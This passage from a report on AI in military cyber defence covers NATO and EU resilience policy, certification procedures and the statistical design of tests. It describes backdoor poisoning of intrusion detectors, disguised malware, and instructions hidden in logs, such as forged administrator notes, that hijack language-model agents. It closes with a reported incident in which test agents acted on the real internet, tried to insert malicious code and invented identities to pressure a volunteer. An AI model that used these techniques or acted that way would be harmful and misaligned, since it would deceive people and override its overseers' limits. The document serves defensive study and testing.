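In the CrowdStrike case, outsiders could read the company's own analysis and test its account in court, where shareholders quoted former employees who alleged that it had "no test plans and no quality assurance team". Outsiders could probably not do the same for a military network. In 2021 NATO promised to assess risks before deploying AI, but it did not promise to publish those assessments or the self-assessments that teams complete with the Data and AI Review Board's tools. Secrecy protects headquarters from attackers, but it also spares careless ones embarrassment. Critics can reasonably object that outsiders cannot tell a headquarters that tests its tools carefully from one that only fills in the form.

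Operational security is also a serious reason to limit disclosure. NATO's 2021 strategy warns that hostile states and others will probably try to exploit "defects or limitations" in the Allies' AI. An intruder who knew that a tool isolates no more than ten laptops an hour could set off ten false alarms and then attack an eleventh machine. Publishing an assessment that lists the kinds of attack a detector misses would help intruders evade it.

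This reply justifies withholding details that would help an attacker, but not the whole file. In its strategy, NATO also expects adversaries to spread disinformation that makes the public distrust military AI, and officials who have published nothing will find false stories harder to rebut. CrowdStrike's analysis shows that even technical details can be published safely. The company first blocked the kind of file that caused the crash, then described the flaw in detail while some of its fixes were still on their way to customers.

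A NATO body or a defence ministry could publish these documents with little risk:

- a list of the actions its AI tools may take and the level of human oversight for each, without the thresholds or hourly limits;
- a chart of who answers for each step, by role and not by name;
- the blank form for risk assessments, and a short summary of each completed one with the date and the office that approved it;
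- yearly totals of automated isolations, how many were mistaken and how long reversal took, released some months late;
- an analysis of each serious failure, once engineers have fixed the cause.

A cyber defence organisation that publishes summaries of its assessments should withhold the raw logs, detection rules, network maps, and results that show which shifts or models perform worst. A parliamentary committee with clearance can check the summaries on the public's behalf. Each year, it could pick five at random, request the full assessments, and report how many existed and matched the summaries.

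## Preparing for attacks on the AI and for its failure

An AI cyber defence tool may fail during an attack, possibly because the attacker disabled or deceived it first. Good records help people understand the failure afterwards, but a headquarters also has to keep working while it lasts. NATO and the EU both treat this as a matter of resilience, which broadly means keeping essential functions running during an attack or failure and restoring them afterwards.

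### What NATO and the EU mean by resilience

Mission assurance is the most useful term for military networks. NATO's *AJP-3.20*, the 2020 cyberspace doctrine, defines it as a process "to protect or ensure the continued function and resilience of capabilities and assets" that NATO's essential functions depend on. The older idea of information assurance focuses on protecting data and systems, while mission assurance also considers the effect on the operation. For example, a headquarters that switches off its drone defences to remove an intruder protects its data and systems but puts the operation at risk.

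The same NATO doctrine counts protection against internal failures as part of cyber security, because an accidental failure can disrupt an operation as much as an attack. This rule is useful for AI because people may not know for days whether a model was sabotaged or malfunctioned.

Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that plans how the alliance's forces should develop, defines resilience more broadly. Its *What Resilience Means for NATO and Why It Matters Now* (2025) describes military resilience as the continuous ability of NATO's forces to deter, defend and, when Allies ask, support civil authorities. Because the forces rely on civilian infrastructure and public support, the command treats the three as layers that have to hold together.

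NATO's seven baseline requirements for the civilian layer cover continuity of government, energy, uncontrolled movement of people, food and water, mass casualties, communications, and transport. The Allies agreed them at their 2016 Warsaw summit, where they also called civil preparedness "above all a national responsibility" in their resilience commitment. The requirements are meant to keep critical services available to society and the armed forces at all times, according to NATO's *Prepare, protect, prevail* (2026). The Brussels Times' *NATO sets out resilience plan to safeguard crucial services during crises* reports that NATO first made them public in September 2026.

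None of NATO's resilience requirements is specifically about AI, but the one on communications comes close. According to CIMIC-COE, a NATO-affiliated centre for civil-military cooperation, it calls for backup capacity and for particular attention to new technologies whose critical components are under foreign or private control. An AI model that an American company runs in its own cloud fits that description. The revised version also requires networks to give military users priority access, according to Defence24's *NATO’s 2026 resilience requirements tie civilian systems to defence plans*. NATO (2026) also wants governments to identify essential suppliers, so a ministry could reasonably count its AI supplier among them.

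The EU has approached resilience mainly through institutions and funding. Its *Cyber Solidarity Act* (2025) aims to improve resilience but does not list it among its defined terms. The Act, in force since 4 February 2025 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025), set up a European Cybersecurity Alert System, a mechanism for helping states in an emergency and a procedure for reviewing serious incidents.

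The alert system, which states may choose to join, links national cyber hubs and cross-border hubs that at least three states run together. The EU pays up to 75 per cent of the cost of a cross-border hub's tools and up to half of its running costs. In return, the states running the hub must set targets for helping to develop advanced tools such as AI. The European Commission expects the hubs to use AI to detect threats and share warnings with authorities across borders. The Act's rules on the alert system do not specify who must approve an AI's actions, although this matters less for hubs that warn people than for a tool that disconnects computers.

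Participating states must also secure the network and the data they share through it. This rule is the most relevant to attacks on the AI itself, because partners may train their detectors on shared data. If one hub passed on corrupted records, detectors in several countries could develop the same weakness.

### Four ways to attack the tool

**Corrupted training data** can leave a hidden weakness, called a backdoor, in a detector. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues, most of them at the defence company Thales, tested this in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026). They used a public dataset that describes each network connection with more than 80 measurements, and altered a few training records so that the detector learned to treat a particular value, such as an unusual time between packets, as a sign of harmless traffic. An attacker who knows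 this trigger can add it to hostile traffic to make it look harmless.

The trigger got 28 per cent of password-guessing attacks past the detector when 0.001 per cent of the records were altered. It got 79 per cent through at 0.002 per cent and all of them through at 0.005 per cent, which is 500 records in a training set of 10 million connections. The detector performed almost as well as before on ordinary traffic, so a standard accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor.

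To find the trigger, Spelter and colleagues trained a second model on a small set of data they could trust, then varied one measurement at a time and looked for differences between the two models. In one published comparison, the corrupted measurement ranked second on the list of suspected triggers, behind an uncorrupted one. Once the trigger is found, the owner can delete the suspect records and train a new detector. If the records are unavailable, the owner can disable the parts of the network that respond most to the trigger and retrain briefly on clean data. This second repair cut the attack's success rate to between 1 and 3 per cent at four of the five levels of corruption, but left it at 26 per cent at the 0.005 per cent level. The method reduces the risk if the owner has kept some data that nobody could have tampered with, but it cannot guarantee that a detector is clean.

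Such attacks are probably harder outside a laboratory. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) notes that researchers consider backdoors in intrusion detection difficult to plant. In the attack it studies, the attacker must both insert the trigger and change the label in the training data. The paper suggests some realistic routes, including a poisoned dataset on a public hosting site and a bribe to a data-labelling company. A military buyer should therefore ask the supplier where the training data came from and who labelled it.

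Malware authors can disguise a file as harmless by changing how it looks without changing what it does, for example by adding unused space. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) tested disguised malware on commercial antivirus products. Most of the ten leading products resisted well, but certain others were highly vulnerable. Buyers therefore cannot assume that a product will resist disguised malware just because its competitors do.

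One countermeasure is a second detector that looks for files unlike those in the training data and sends the strangest to a person. The malware then has to look harmless to one model and ordinary to the other. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies attackers who try to fool both. These attackers lack full access to the defender's models, but they know a tenth of the training files and use them to build a substitute model to practise on, so keeping a model secret gives only partial protection. In most of the experiments a person could inspect only 500 files, and a headquarters might manage far fewer. An attacker could fill the inspection list with odd but harmless files and send the real malware the same day.

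**Hidden instructions** in logs can manipulate language models that read them. Logs record the web addresses an intruder requests and the usernames they try, so the intruder can use either to insert a sentence addressed to the model. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested this with artificial logs on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. With no defences, the attacks succeeded 26.6 per cent of the time on average. The strongest defence, which marked the log text as untrusted and restricted the model to fixed answers, cut this to 11.8 per cent.

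The average understates the risk, because two of the four types of attack almost never worked and an attacker would not choose them. When an attack used a forged note from a security administrator, the model labelled 33 per cent of malicious entries harmless under the strongest defence, compared with 15 per cent when the log text was only marked as untrusted. Summaries were the most vulnerable. Text that imitated the end of the log, followed by a false verdict, distorted 96 per cent of summaries without defences and 38 per cent with the strongest one. A commander who reads only the AI's morning summary is therefore more exposed than an analyst who opens each alert. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the model cite the log field supporting any "harmless" verdict, and that a person review important cases.

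Agents that can run commands carry more risk. In *LogJack* (2026), instructions hidden in cloud logs hijacked Llama 3.3 70B in 86.2 per cent of trials, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none of 160. Scanning the logs for hidden instructions failed because the log formatting disguised them. Checking the agent's commands before they ran worked better because dangerous commands are easier to recognise.

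Zero failures in 160 trials is a good result but does not prove that an agent is immune. An agent that fails 1 per cent of the time would pass 160 independent trials without a mistake about one time in five. An attacker who sent that agent 100 malicious instructions would have a 63 per cent chance that at least one worked.

**Theft of access rights** is dangerous because a containment tool needs powerful rights, such as the right to disable accounts and disconnect computers. An attacker who steals its credentials can use them to lock out the headquarters. Hijacking the agent has much the same result without any theft, so the *LogJack* rates also indicate how easily an outsider could use an agent's rights.

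The usual countermeasure is to give each program only the rights its task requires. The language model that reads logs does not need the right to disable anything. It can send requests to a small separate program that has that right and checks each request against the commander's permission, which in the earlier example covers ten listed laptops an hour. An attacker who controlled the model could then cause a nuisance by isolating ten laptops an hour, but could not disable the radar server.

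### Whether AI brings a new kind of weakness

The Atlantic Council argues that integrating AI into military systems creates no vulnerabilities "fundamentally new in kind" compared with existing cyber risks. The consequences differ, however, because NATO may come to depend on AI to see, decide and act under pressure.

Theft of access rights easily fits this claim. So do disguised inputs, because malware authors hid their code from simpler detectors long before anyone used machine learning.

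Hidden instructions are harder to defend against. They resemble SQL injection, an old attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers learned to prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, but a language model receives both as one stream of text. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, marking the untrusted parts of that text reduced the attacks but did not eliminate them, and there is still no reliable fix.

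Corrupted training data is similar to a tampered software update, but the damage is harder to remove. An investigator can delete a malicious line from an update and show that it is gone, whereas a corrupted detector has no such line to delete. Spelter and colleagues' repair sometimes left a quarter of the attacks working.

The Atlantic Council's claim therefore holds for how attackers get in but is much weaker for how defenders recover. The Council supports this distinction itself when it warns that complex AI systems can make foreign interference hard to tell from a system failure, which leaves a commander unsure whether to call an engineer or report an attack. An owner who accepted the claim without qualification might rely on patches and password controls, which do little to fix a model that has learned the wrong thing.

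The consequences also depend on how much a headquarters relies on the AI, so they are not automatically graver. NATO's doctrine similarly relates a nation's vulnerability in cyberspace to how much it depends on cyberspace. Losing an AI that sorts alerts is an inconvenience if the nine analysts who use it could do the job themselves the next day, but it could be a crisis if the headquarters has since cut the team to three.

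### Zero Trust and layered backup

NATO's January 2026 Alliance Digital Strategy calls for Zero Trust principles in all NATO digital infrastructure and layers of backup for mission-critical services.

Under Zero Trust, a system does not trust a user or another system merely because it is already inside the network. NATO's version includes continuous verification and "least privilege access", which means granting only the rights a task requires. A containment tool must therefore prove its identity each time it asks to block an account, and its credentials should expire quickly. The tool also should not trust the logs it reads merely because they come from inside the network.

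Zero Trust protects well against theft of access rights and limits the damage from a hijacked agent. It does little about a corrupted detector, which has a valid identity and stays within its rights but classifies an attack as harmless. Only a separate check or a fallback helps in that case.

The Digital Strategy's backup rule is called PACE, after its four layers: primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. It applies to "mission critical services", which NATO still has to identify and rank. The strategy does not specify whether AI triage is one of them. The owner should treat the AI as critical if the analysts on duty could not protect the most important systems without it.

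NATO asks for solutions that are "redundant and diversified", and diversity is the harder half. Two copies of one model share any backdoor. Two models from one supplier can disappear together if its cloud fails or if the company or its government withdraws access. NCIA's plan to add a second model would help only if the two have little in common. For AI triage, the layers might be:

| Layer | How the headquarters sorts alerts | What could defeat it |
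|---|---|---|
| Primary | A frontier model in a supplier's cloud | A lost connection, hidden instructions, withdrawal of access |
| Alternate | A smaller model from another developer, on the headquarters' own computers | Hidden instructions in the same logs, local power failure |
| Contingency | Fixed rules that staff wrote beforehand, with analysts reading what is left | Too few analysts |
| Emergency | People watch a short list of essential systems and give orders by phone or radio | Exhaustion, loss of power |

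The alternate layer reads the same hostile text as the primary, so one attack could defeat both. The contingency layer is useful because its fixed rules, however crude, do not follow instructions contained in that text.

### A headquarters without its AI

Suppose that during an attack the AI marks several real alerts as harmless and an analyst notices. Nobody knows whether the intruder deceived the model or a recent update broke it. NATO's doctrine treats both as security problems, so the duty officer can respond before finding out the cause. The officer can withdraw the tool's permission to act, keep its logs as evidence and move to the next layer of defence.

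A headquarters should decide in advance when to switch off the AI. The simulated attacks that supervisors plant to test analysts can also test the AI. The rule might be that if the AI misses two of these attacks in an hour, the officer switches it off without waiting for anyone's consent.

The earlier example network has 100,000 events a day, 10 of them real attacks. If the detector survives and only the AI that sorts its alerts is gone, people have about 110 alerts to read. If the detector is also unreliable and the headquarters falls back on fixed rules that wrongly flag 1 per cent of harmless events, they have about 1,010. At a realistic 50 alerts per analyst per shift, with three shifts a day, the headquarters would need:

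| What still works | Alerts a day | Analyst shifts a day | Analysts on duty at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector, without AI triage | 110 | 3 | 1 |
| Fixed rules only | 1,010 | 21 | 7 |
| Nothing, so people read every event | 100,000 | 2,000 | 667 |

Losing triage alone is manageable and reading everything is impossible, so the middle row is the case to plan for. It requires 21 shifts a day, or 147 a week, which would take 30 people working five shifts each, before any leave or sickness. An attack that doubled the number of alerts would also double the staff needed.

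If the headquarters has only three analysts on each shift, they can read 450 alerts a day and will leave 560 unread, so the queue grows by about 23 an hour. If they read alerts in the order they arrive, a new alert after eight hours waits ten hours to be read, which is far too long if the intruder takes over a new machine every ten minutes.

The analysts therefore have to choose which work to drop. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), an Estonian doctrine proposed by a group of officials, company experts and academics, begins with the advice "Choose what must not fail". It aims to keep incidents from being decisive, since no country can prevent all of them. A headquarters can likewise decide before an attack what must not fail on its own network.

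Of the 1,010 alerts, perhaps 150 concern the drone defences, the command systems and administrators' accounts, and 300 concern gateways to the internet and to other Allies. Three analysts on each shift can only just cover those. They would stop reading alerts from staff laptops, reported suspicious emails and outsiders' routine scans of the network, and would postpone patch checks and weekly reports.

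If attacks were spread evenly across the alerts, five or six of the day's ten would be among the alerts that nobody reads. The number could be higher, because intruders often start with an ordinary laptop. So the headquarters should also cut the unwatched machines off from the watched ones, for example by blocking all laptops from the servers that support the drone defences. This would be less convenient for staff, but intruders could no longer use a stolen laptop to reach important systems.

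Automatic isolation is a poor substitute for this separation. With fixed rules, only about 1 per cent of alerts are real, but a ten-hour wait lets each missed intruder do much more damage. If the harm from delay rose from 200 hours of work to 2,000, the formula's threshold for isolating a laptop without approval would fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, which would justify isolating every flagged laptop. That could shut down most of a headquarters with 400 laptops in a day, which may be what the attacker wants, so the limit of ten isolations an hour should stay.

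Outside help is unlikely to arrive on the first night of an incident. NATO's rapid reaction team cannot go to an Ally until the North Atlantic Council approves. The EU's emergency mechanism supports states on request, and its stated objectives concern critical sectors of the economy more than military networks. NATO's cyber chief, Ellermann-Kingombe, said in November 2026 that Allies should hold realistic exercises in "prioritisation, information-sharing, surge support and continuity", according to The Brussels Times. He also spoke of withstanding disruption to AI-enabled capabilities.

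Restoring the AI needs as much care as switching it off. Engineers can load a version saved before the problem began and test it on recorded alerts with known answers. If corrupted data caused the problem, the saved version may contain the same backdoor, so they also need trusted data for comparison. They should restore the tool's permission to read logs first and its permission to isolate computers some days later.

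### Keeping the skill to work by hand

NATO's wording on backup refers to "technical solutions", but the contingency and emergency layers consist mostly of people. A headquarters can test a spare server by turning it on, but analysts who have relied on an AI for two years may have become slower without anyone noticing, because the AI makes up for it every day.

A slower analyst reduces the backup's capacity. If reading an alert by hand took seven and a half minutes instead of five, each analyst would get through 33 in a shift instead of 50. The headquarters relying on fixed rules would then need 31 analyst shifts a day instead of 21, and the three analysts on duty would read only about 300 of the 1,010 alerts. The gateways would also go partly unwatched.

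The Atlantic Council calls people the most vulnerable element of military AI, partly because they risk losing skills as they hand tasks to machines. It recommends that NATO keep the ability to pass on information through "rehearsed secondary systems". NATO's Digital Strategy requires training in how to work with AI, including responsible use and trust in machine-supported operations, but it does not require staff to be able to work without AI.

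NATO's civilian requirements are stricter on this point. CIMIC-COE describes the first as requiring states to have trained people who can operate critical infrastructure and restore it after an enemy attack. The owner of a cyber defence tool could apply that standard by requiring each shift to include someone who can triage alerts by hand.

Recruitment makes the problem worse over time. New analysts usually learn by sorting routine alerts, the work an AI takes over first. A headquarters could have enough experienced analysts today and no replacements for them in five years.

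Regular practice without the AI takes little time. One shift a month is about 5 per cent of an analyst's working time. Alternatively, the team could read a tenth of the day's 110 alerts by hand before seeing the AI's verdicts, which takes about 55 minutes. Neither option prepares analysts for a queue of 1,010 alerts, so teams still need larger exercises to practise handling the overload and deciding what to drop.

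Raieste and colleagues argue that defence at human pace is no longer enough, but manual practice is still worthwhile because the manual layer only has to protect a short list of systems until the AI is working again. Skilled people are also needed to notice when the AI has failed. The duty officer in the example learned of the failure because an analyst recognised real attacks that the AI had classified as harmless. An analyst who had never sorted alerts without the AI would probably have accepted its classifications, and the headquarters would have gone on using it.

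## Testing and certifying the system before use

It is better to find an AI tool's weaknesses before it goes live than during an attack, when its owner would have to fall back on fixed rules and tired analysts. NATO promised a common standard for certifying responsible AI by the end of 2023, but there is no public sign that it has issued one. For now, the owner has to adopt a national procedure for deciding how much evidence is enough, then design tests to produce that evidence.

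### The Data and AI Review Board

In October 2022, NATO's defence ministers agreed to set up the Data and AI Review Board to help people apply the Principles of Responsible Use. Each member state nominates one person, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. When the board first met in February 2023, its members included lawyers, engineers, military personnel and ethicists, according to NATO (2023).

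The board writes guidance and gives the Allies a place to compare practice. The leaders of NATO's own AI projects "will periodically complete self-assessments" of how well they follow the principles. Allies can choose whether to use the same toolkits at home. NATO's public description of the board does not mention any power to inspect a system, reject a self-assessment or keep a tool out of service.

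Self-assessment has some value because a project leader knows the tool better than any outsider, and filling in a form may reveal gaps, such as nobody being able to switch the tool off at night. But the project leader usually wants the project to succeed, and can answer "yes" to a question about reliability without having measured anything. The form is much more useful if the owner attaches a test result to each answer and has someone outside the project sign the form.

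NATO also tells the board that its work must "not raise unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance". This is reasonable up to a point, since a year of paperwork for a simple traffic filter would leave the network less safe. The wording still allows necessary barriers, but the public text does not explain who decides which ones are necessary, and a project leader with a deadline could call almost any test unnecessary.

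### The missing certification standard

The ministers made a certification standard the board's first task. Work began in February 2023, and NATO expected to finish by the end of the year. The standard would include quality controls and translate the principles into "concrete checks and balances", especially for governability, traceability and reliability. Both companies and military bodies would use it.

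Later documents show little progress. A headquarters presentation from May 2024, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), described the board's aims but mentioned no finished standard. Two months later, in its revised AI strategy, NATO still planned to develop "a baseline recommendation of best practices" for testing and certification. In November 2024, the British defence ministry wrote that the board "is developing" the standard.

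The most recent evidence is NATO's *Innovation and technology* page, updated on 30 November 2026. Its timeline records the start of work on the standard but not its completion, although it includes events as minor as the launch of a pilot product catalogue. McDermid's *Encoded Bias*, a 2026 commentary for the NATO Association of Canada, also treats the certification framework as unfinished.

The standard is therefore almost three years late and probably unfinished. NATO might have issued it internally without an announcement, but that would defeat much of its purpose, which was to help companies and build public trust. Staff at a NATO body should ask the board directly, because they will have to comply with the standard "once issued". Allies agreed in 2025 to bring new technology into their forces within 24 months, and the standard has already taken almost twice as long.

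Even a finished standard would not replace testing. NATO describes it as a process standard, so it would cover how a team works more than how well its product performs. A team could follow every step and still build a tool that misses a fifth of intrusions. McDermid also reports on a 2026 paper from NATO's Science and Technology Organization that proposes a way to assess AI systems against the principles themselves. She notes remaining gaps in measurement, including a trade-off between reducing bias and keeping a model accurate.

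NATO has moved faster on providing test sites. By March 2024, its innovation agency, DIANA, had a network of 182 test centres in 28 countries, and a range in Latvia began its first testing campaign for uncrewed systems in March 2026. NATO wants Allied facilities to be able to determine whether an AI application is safe and follows the principles. But a drone range is of little use for testing a tool that blocks accounts, which needs to be tested on a realistic computer network.

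### How the British procedure works

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, is a detailed, public national procedure. It uses "must" for what the ministry's staff are required to do and "should" for recommended practice. It would apply if the British armed forces wanted to put the account-blocking tool on one of their own networks.

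The team would first check that the procedure covers the tool. Ordinary office software is exempt if the risk from its output is low, but AI that the ministry buys for a specific defence need is covered. The team must take legal advice at the start and analyse the hazards that AI introduces, such as the tool locking out the administrators who supervise it. If the risk is major or higher, the team should also record why it chose AI over existing technology.

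Each of the UK Ministry of Defence's main budget-holding organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to ensure that its AI projects have proper assurance. All have now done so, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). The project team must set out where people are involved in the tool's decisions and who is accountable in each agreed setting. A project with significant ethical risk should also have an ethics manager and an independent check.

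The team then rates the ethical risk by combining how bad the harm could be with how likely it is. The rating determines who has to approve the project:

| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second most senior official, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, which may delegate the decision |

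A tool that blocks only staff laptops would probably receive one of the lower ratings, and one that can isolate the drone defence server a higher one. The rating depends on residual risk, meaning the risk left if the safeguards work as intended. This is a weakness in cyber defence because a team can lower the rating by counting "an analyst will refuse wrong requests" as a safeguard, although about half of the analysts in Microsoft's trial accepted the AI's false "malicious" verdicts. The team should use its own analysts' measured performance when it calculates the rating.

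Before testing, the team must define the conditions in which the tool will work, which the ministry calls its operational design domain. For the blocking tool, these might be a list of laptops, normal peacetime traffic and a staffed night shift. The team must set performance targets for those conditions, and the evidence must be stronger where a failure would do more harm. Where AI replaces human decisions, the team may argue that the AI is no riskier than the people were, but only if somebody has measured the risk of the human decisions.

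The evidence comes from separate data sets for training, testing and verification, and an independent team uses the verification set to check the tool. The tests must cover the whole operational design domain, including its edges, and must show that the tool behaves safely outside it. If the test network differs from the real one, the team must analyse the differences. It must also tell the person who owns the risk about any known weakness it cannot remove.

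After approval, the team must monitor the tool's performance and take it out of use if it behaves outside acceptable limits. After each update to the AI, the team must test both the new behaviour and the old, because retraining can make a model lose earlier abilities. If another organisation takes over the tool, its own responsible officer must understand and accept the risk. Every year, each main organisation's board sends the ministry's second most senior official a statement of assurance, with evidence that auditors can check.

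The procedure's main strength is that it assigns each decision to a particular person at a particular level, which NATO's public texts do not do. Its main weakness is that it lacks numerical standards. The ministry requires monitoring "at an appropriate rate" and confidence in proportion to the risk, so two teams could set very different pass marks for the same tool. The ministry also describes the procedure as "the aiming point or ideal end state" and lets teams adapt requirements they cannot meet, provided they assess the added risk. The second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for an AI ethics tool developed with the British government's defence laboratory.

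CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* points out that a system that tested well can fail six months into use, and that nobody has yet turned the duty to monitor into concrete contract terms. A June 2026 review by Cockburn and Farrow, listed by Pulse Augur, covers the practical difficulties of applying the directive. The ministry's Defence AI Centre has since added an AI Practitioner's Handbook, which the law firm Burges Salmon considers an important indication of the evidence the ministry expects. Ministries elsewhere that lack such a procedure could adapt the British one or draw on the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025).

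### Designing the test

The owner should write down what the tests need to show before running any of them. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for American defence, organises this work around explicit "assurance claims", each with its own evidence. "The tool is reliable" is too vague to test, but a test could disprove "the tool isolates fewer than 5 per cent of healthy laptops that behave oddly", so a pass would be useful evidence.

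The tests need a practice network, often called a cyber range, that imitates the real one closely enough for the tool to behave as it would there. For a headquarters, that means copies of staff laptops, service accounts, a server sending invented radar tracks, and software that generates ordinary traffic. Odd but harmless events, such as an officer logging in from a hotel or IT support installing a remote-access program, matter most because the tool will look much better than it is if the tests leave them out.

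A red team, testers who play the attacker, then breaks in. It should use both known and new techniques, including disguised malware and instructions hidden in the logs. The red team keeps its own record of what it did and when, because the tool's log cannot show an intrusion that the tool failed to detect. Some trials should test whether the tool exceeds its limits when given the opportunity, for example by leaving an administrator's password in a file or making the attacker's server abroad easy to reach. The testers should also withdraw the tool's permission halfway through an incident and check that it stops.

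| Measure | What to count | How the figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Missed intrusions | Attacks in the red team's record that the tool never acted on | A good average can hide one type of attack that nearly always works |
| Wrong isolations | Healthy machines that the tool disconnected | Too few odd but harmless events make the tool look accurate |
| Time to contain | Minutes from the red team's first access to a confirmed disconnection | A median hides the slowest cases |
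| Actions outside limits | Every command beyond the tool's permission, including blocked ones | Counting only the successful ones hides the attempts |

### A worked test

Suppose the owner wants to claim that the tool exceeds its limits in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. As with the 160 clean trials in *LogJack*, a spotless record may be luck. A tool that fails 1 per cent of the time has a 0.99ⁿ chance of passing *n* independent trials in a row. For 95 per cent confidence, the owner needs enough trials to push that chance below 5 per cent:

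0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The owner therefore needs 299 trials without an error. Dividing 3 by the claimed error rate gives a good estimate of the number needed, so a claim of less than 0.1 per cent needs about 3,000 trials without an error. If the tool makes one error, the owner can still support the 1 per cent claim, but needs 473 trials in total.

A test of this size can reject good tools. A tool that exceeds its limits in 0.5 per cent of cases meets the requirement, yet it would get through 299 trials without an error only about 22 per cent of the time. To avoid this, the owner has to run more trials and allow a few errors. The owner has to fix the number of errors allowed beforehand, because otherwise someone can always find a reason to excuse the latest one.

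In this example, the testers run 300 staged intrusions, 300 odd but harmless events and 300 attempts to lure the tool past its limits. At 20 minutes each, including the time to reset the network, the 900 trials take 300 hours. Ten copies of the practice network would cut that to 30 hours. The results are:

| Result | Count | Rate in the test | True rate, with 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
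| Intrusions missed | 24 of 300 | 8% | Below about 11% |
| Intrusions missed or contained after more than 10 minutes | 54 of 300 | 18% | Below about 22% |
| Healthy laptops isolated | 6 of 300 | 2% | Below about 4% |
| Actions outside limits | 0 of 300 | 0% | Below 1% |

The median time to contain an intrusion might be four minutes, but in 30 of the trials the tool took more than 10 minutes, by which time the intruder in the earlier example has reached a second machine. For an owner who wants to prevent that, the failure rate is 18 per cent, more than double the rate of missed intrusions.

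Suppose that 20 of the 24 missed intrusions came from the 30 attacks that hid instructions in the logs. The tool would then have missed two-thirds of those attacks but only 4 of the other 270. A real attacker who discovered this would use hidden instructions every time, so the 8 per cent average would no longer apply. The owner should fix the weakness and retest the tool with far more than 30 such attacks, since even 30 trials without a miss would only support a claim that it misses no more than about 10 per cent of them.

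The test is also a poor guide to how many isolations will be correct in service. Of the 282 laptops that the tool isolated in the test, 276 (98 per cent) were compromised, but half of the relevant trials were attacks. If the live network had one intrusion for every 100 unusual but harmless events, the tool would isolate more than two healthy laptops for every compromised one, and fewer than a third of its isolations would be correct. That share is still far above the 1 per cent threshold for isolating a laptop without approval, but well below the 71 per cent threshold for the command server.

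The owner can estimate false alarms on ordinary traffic by running the tool on the live network without letting it act, and recording what it would have done. Showing that it flags fewer than one harmless event in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmless events with no false alarms, less than a third of a day's traffic on the example network. Analysts have to check only the events it flags. This method cannot show the effects of a wrong isolation, because nothing is disconnected, so the practice network is still needed.

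Zero breaches in 300 attempts is reassuring, but the true rate could still be just under 1 per cent, which would mean almost one breach a day for a tool that handles 100 cases daily. The owner should also test the separate program that checks each request against the commander's permission. That program is simple enough for the testers to send it every kind of forbidden command, and it should refuse all of them.

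The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what the tool will face. Running 30 different attacks ten times each produces 300 results, but these show much more about how the tool handles those 30 attacks than about how it would handle a new one.

### Retesting after each update

When the supplier changes the model, the owner should run the same cases on the old and new versions and compare the results case by case, because an update that misses fewer intrusions overall can still miss some that the old version caught. Suppose the old version missed 24 intrusions and the new one misses 18. If the new version catches 15 of those 24 but misses 9 that the old one caught, the defenders have lost protection they relied on. If those 9 include the attack that intruders used last month, the owner may prefer to keep the old version.

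For each retest, the owner also needs some new cases that the supplier has not seen. Otherwise the supplier may tune the model to the known cases, even unintentionally. Cutting the retest to 50 cases would save time, but a clean result would then support only the claim that the error rate is below about 6 per cent. A 30-hour retest after every monthly update is practical if it runs automatically. Until the new version passes, the old one can stay in service, or the tool can raise alerts and leave isolations to people.

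Changes to the environment around an AI tool can matter as much as a new model. The British procedure requires fresh evidence after substantial changes to the system that hosts the AI, such as a new operating system. It also requires staff to monitor whether conditions still match those in the test. For example, when a headquarters moves its email to a commercial cloud, its normal traffic no longer matches the pattern the tool learned, even if the tool is unchanged.

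### What the 2026 exercises tried

NATO's two best-known cyber exercises of late 2026 took different approaches to AI. *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026) reports that Crossed Swords ran in Tallinn from 2 to 6 November with more than 250 participants from over 40 countries. Participants built AI agents there, but the public accounts give no figures for how often these agents made mistakes, exceeded their limits or had to be stopped.

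Cyber Coalition's planners kept AI out of the 2026 exercise, so any future evaluation of the exercise cannot include results for AI defenders. They had reason to be cautious, because a misbehaving agent could have disrupted the whole exercise, but NATO gave up its best chance of the year to watch such an agent work alongside national teams.

Even full results from an exercise would be limited evidence about an AI tool, because an exercise usually runs each scenario once. If an agent handled 20 intrusions perfectly, evaluators could conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, only that it fails less than about 14 per cent of the time. Exercises are better at testing the people who work with the tool. They can show whether the night shift knows how to revoke the tool's access rights, or whether an Ally receives a warning before a shared gateway closes. The organisers could publish the number of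 trials and errors for each type of task without revealing which attacks succeeded.

### Keeping the test under control

An AI agent that exceeds its limits during a test can harm people outside the test. In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking skills of seven models on simulated networks. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the suppliers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the real internet that were outside the scope of the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure a volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

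Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent. A small test can miss a serious problem. At the rate AISI observed, ten independent runs of Mythos 5 would have shown nothing unusual about one time in ten.

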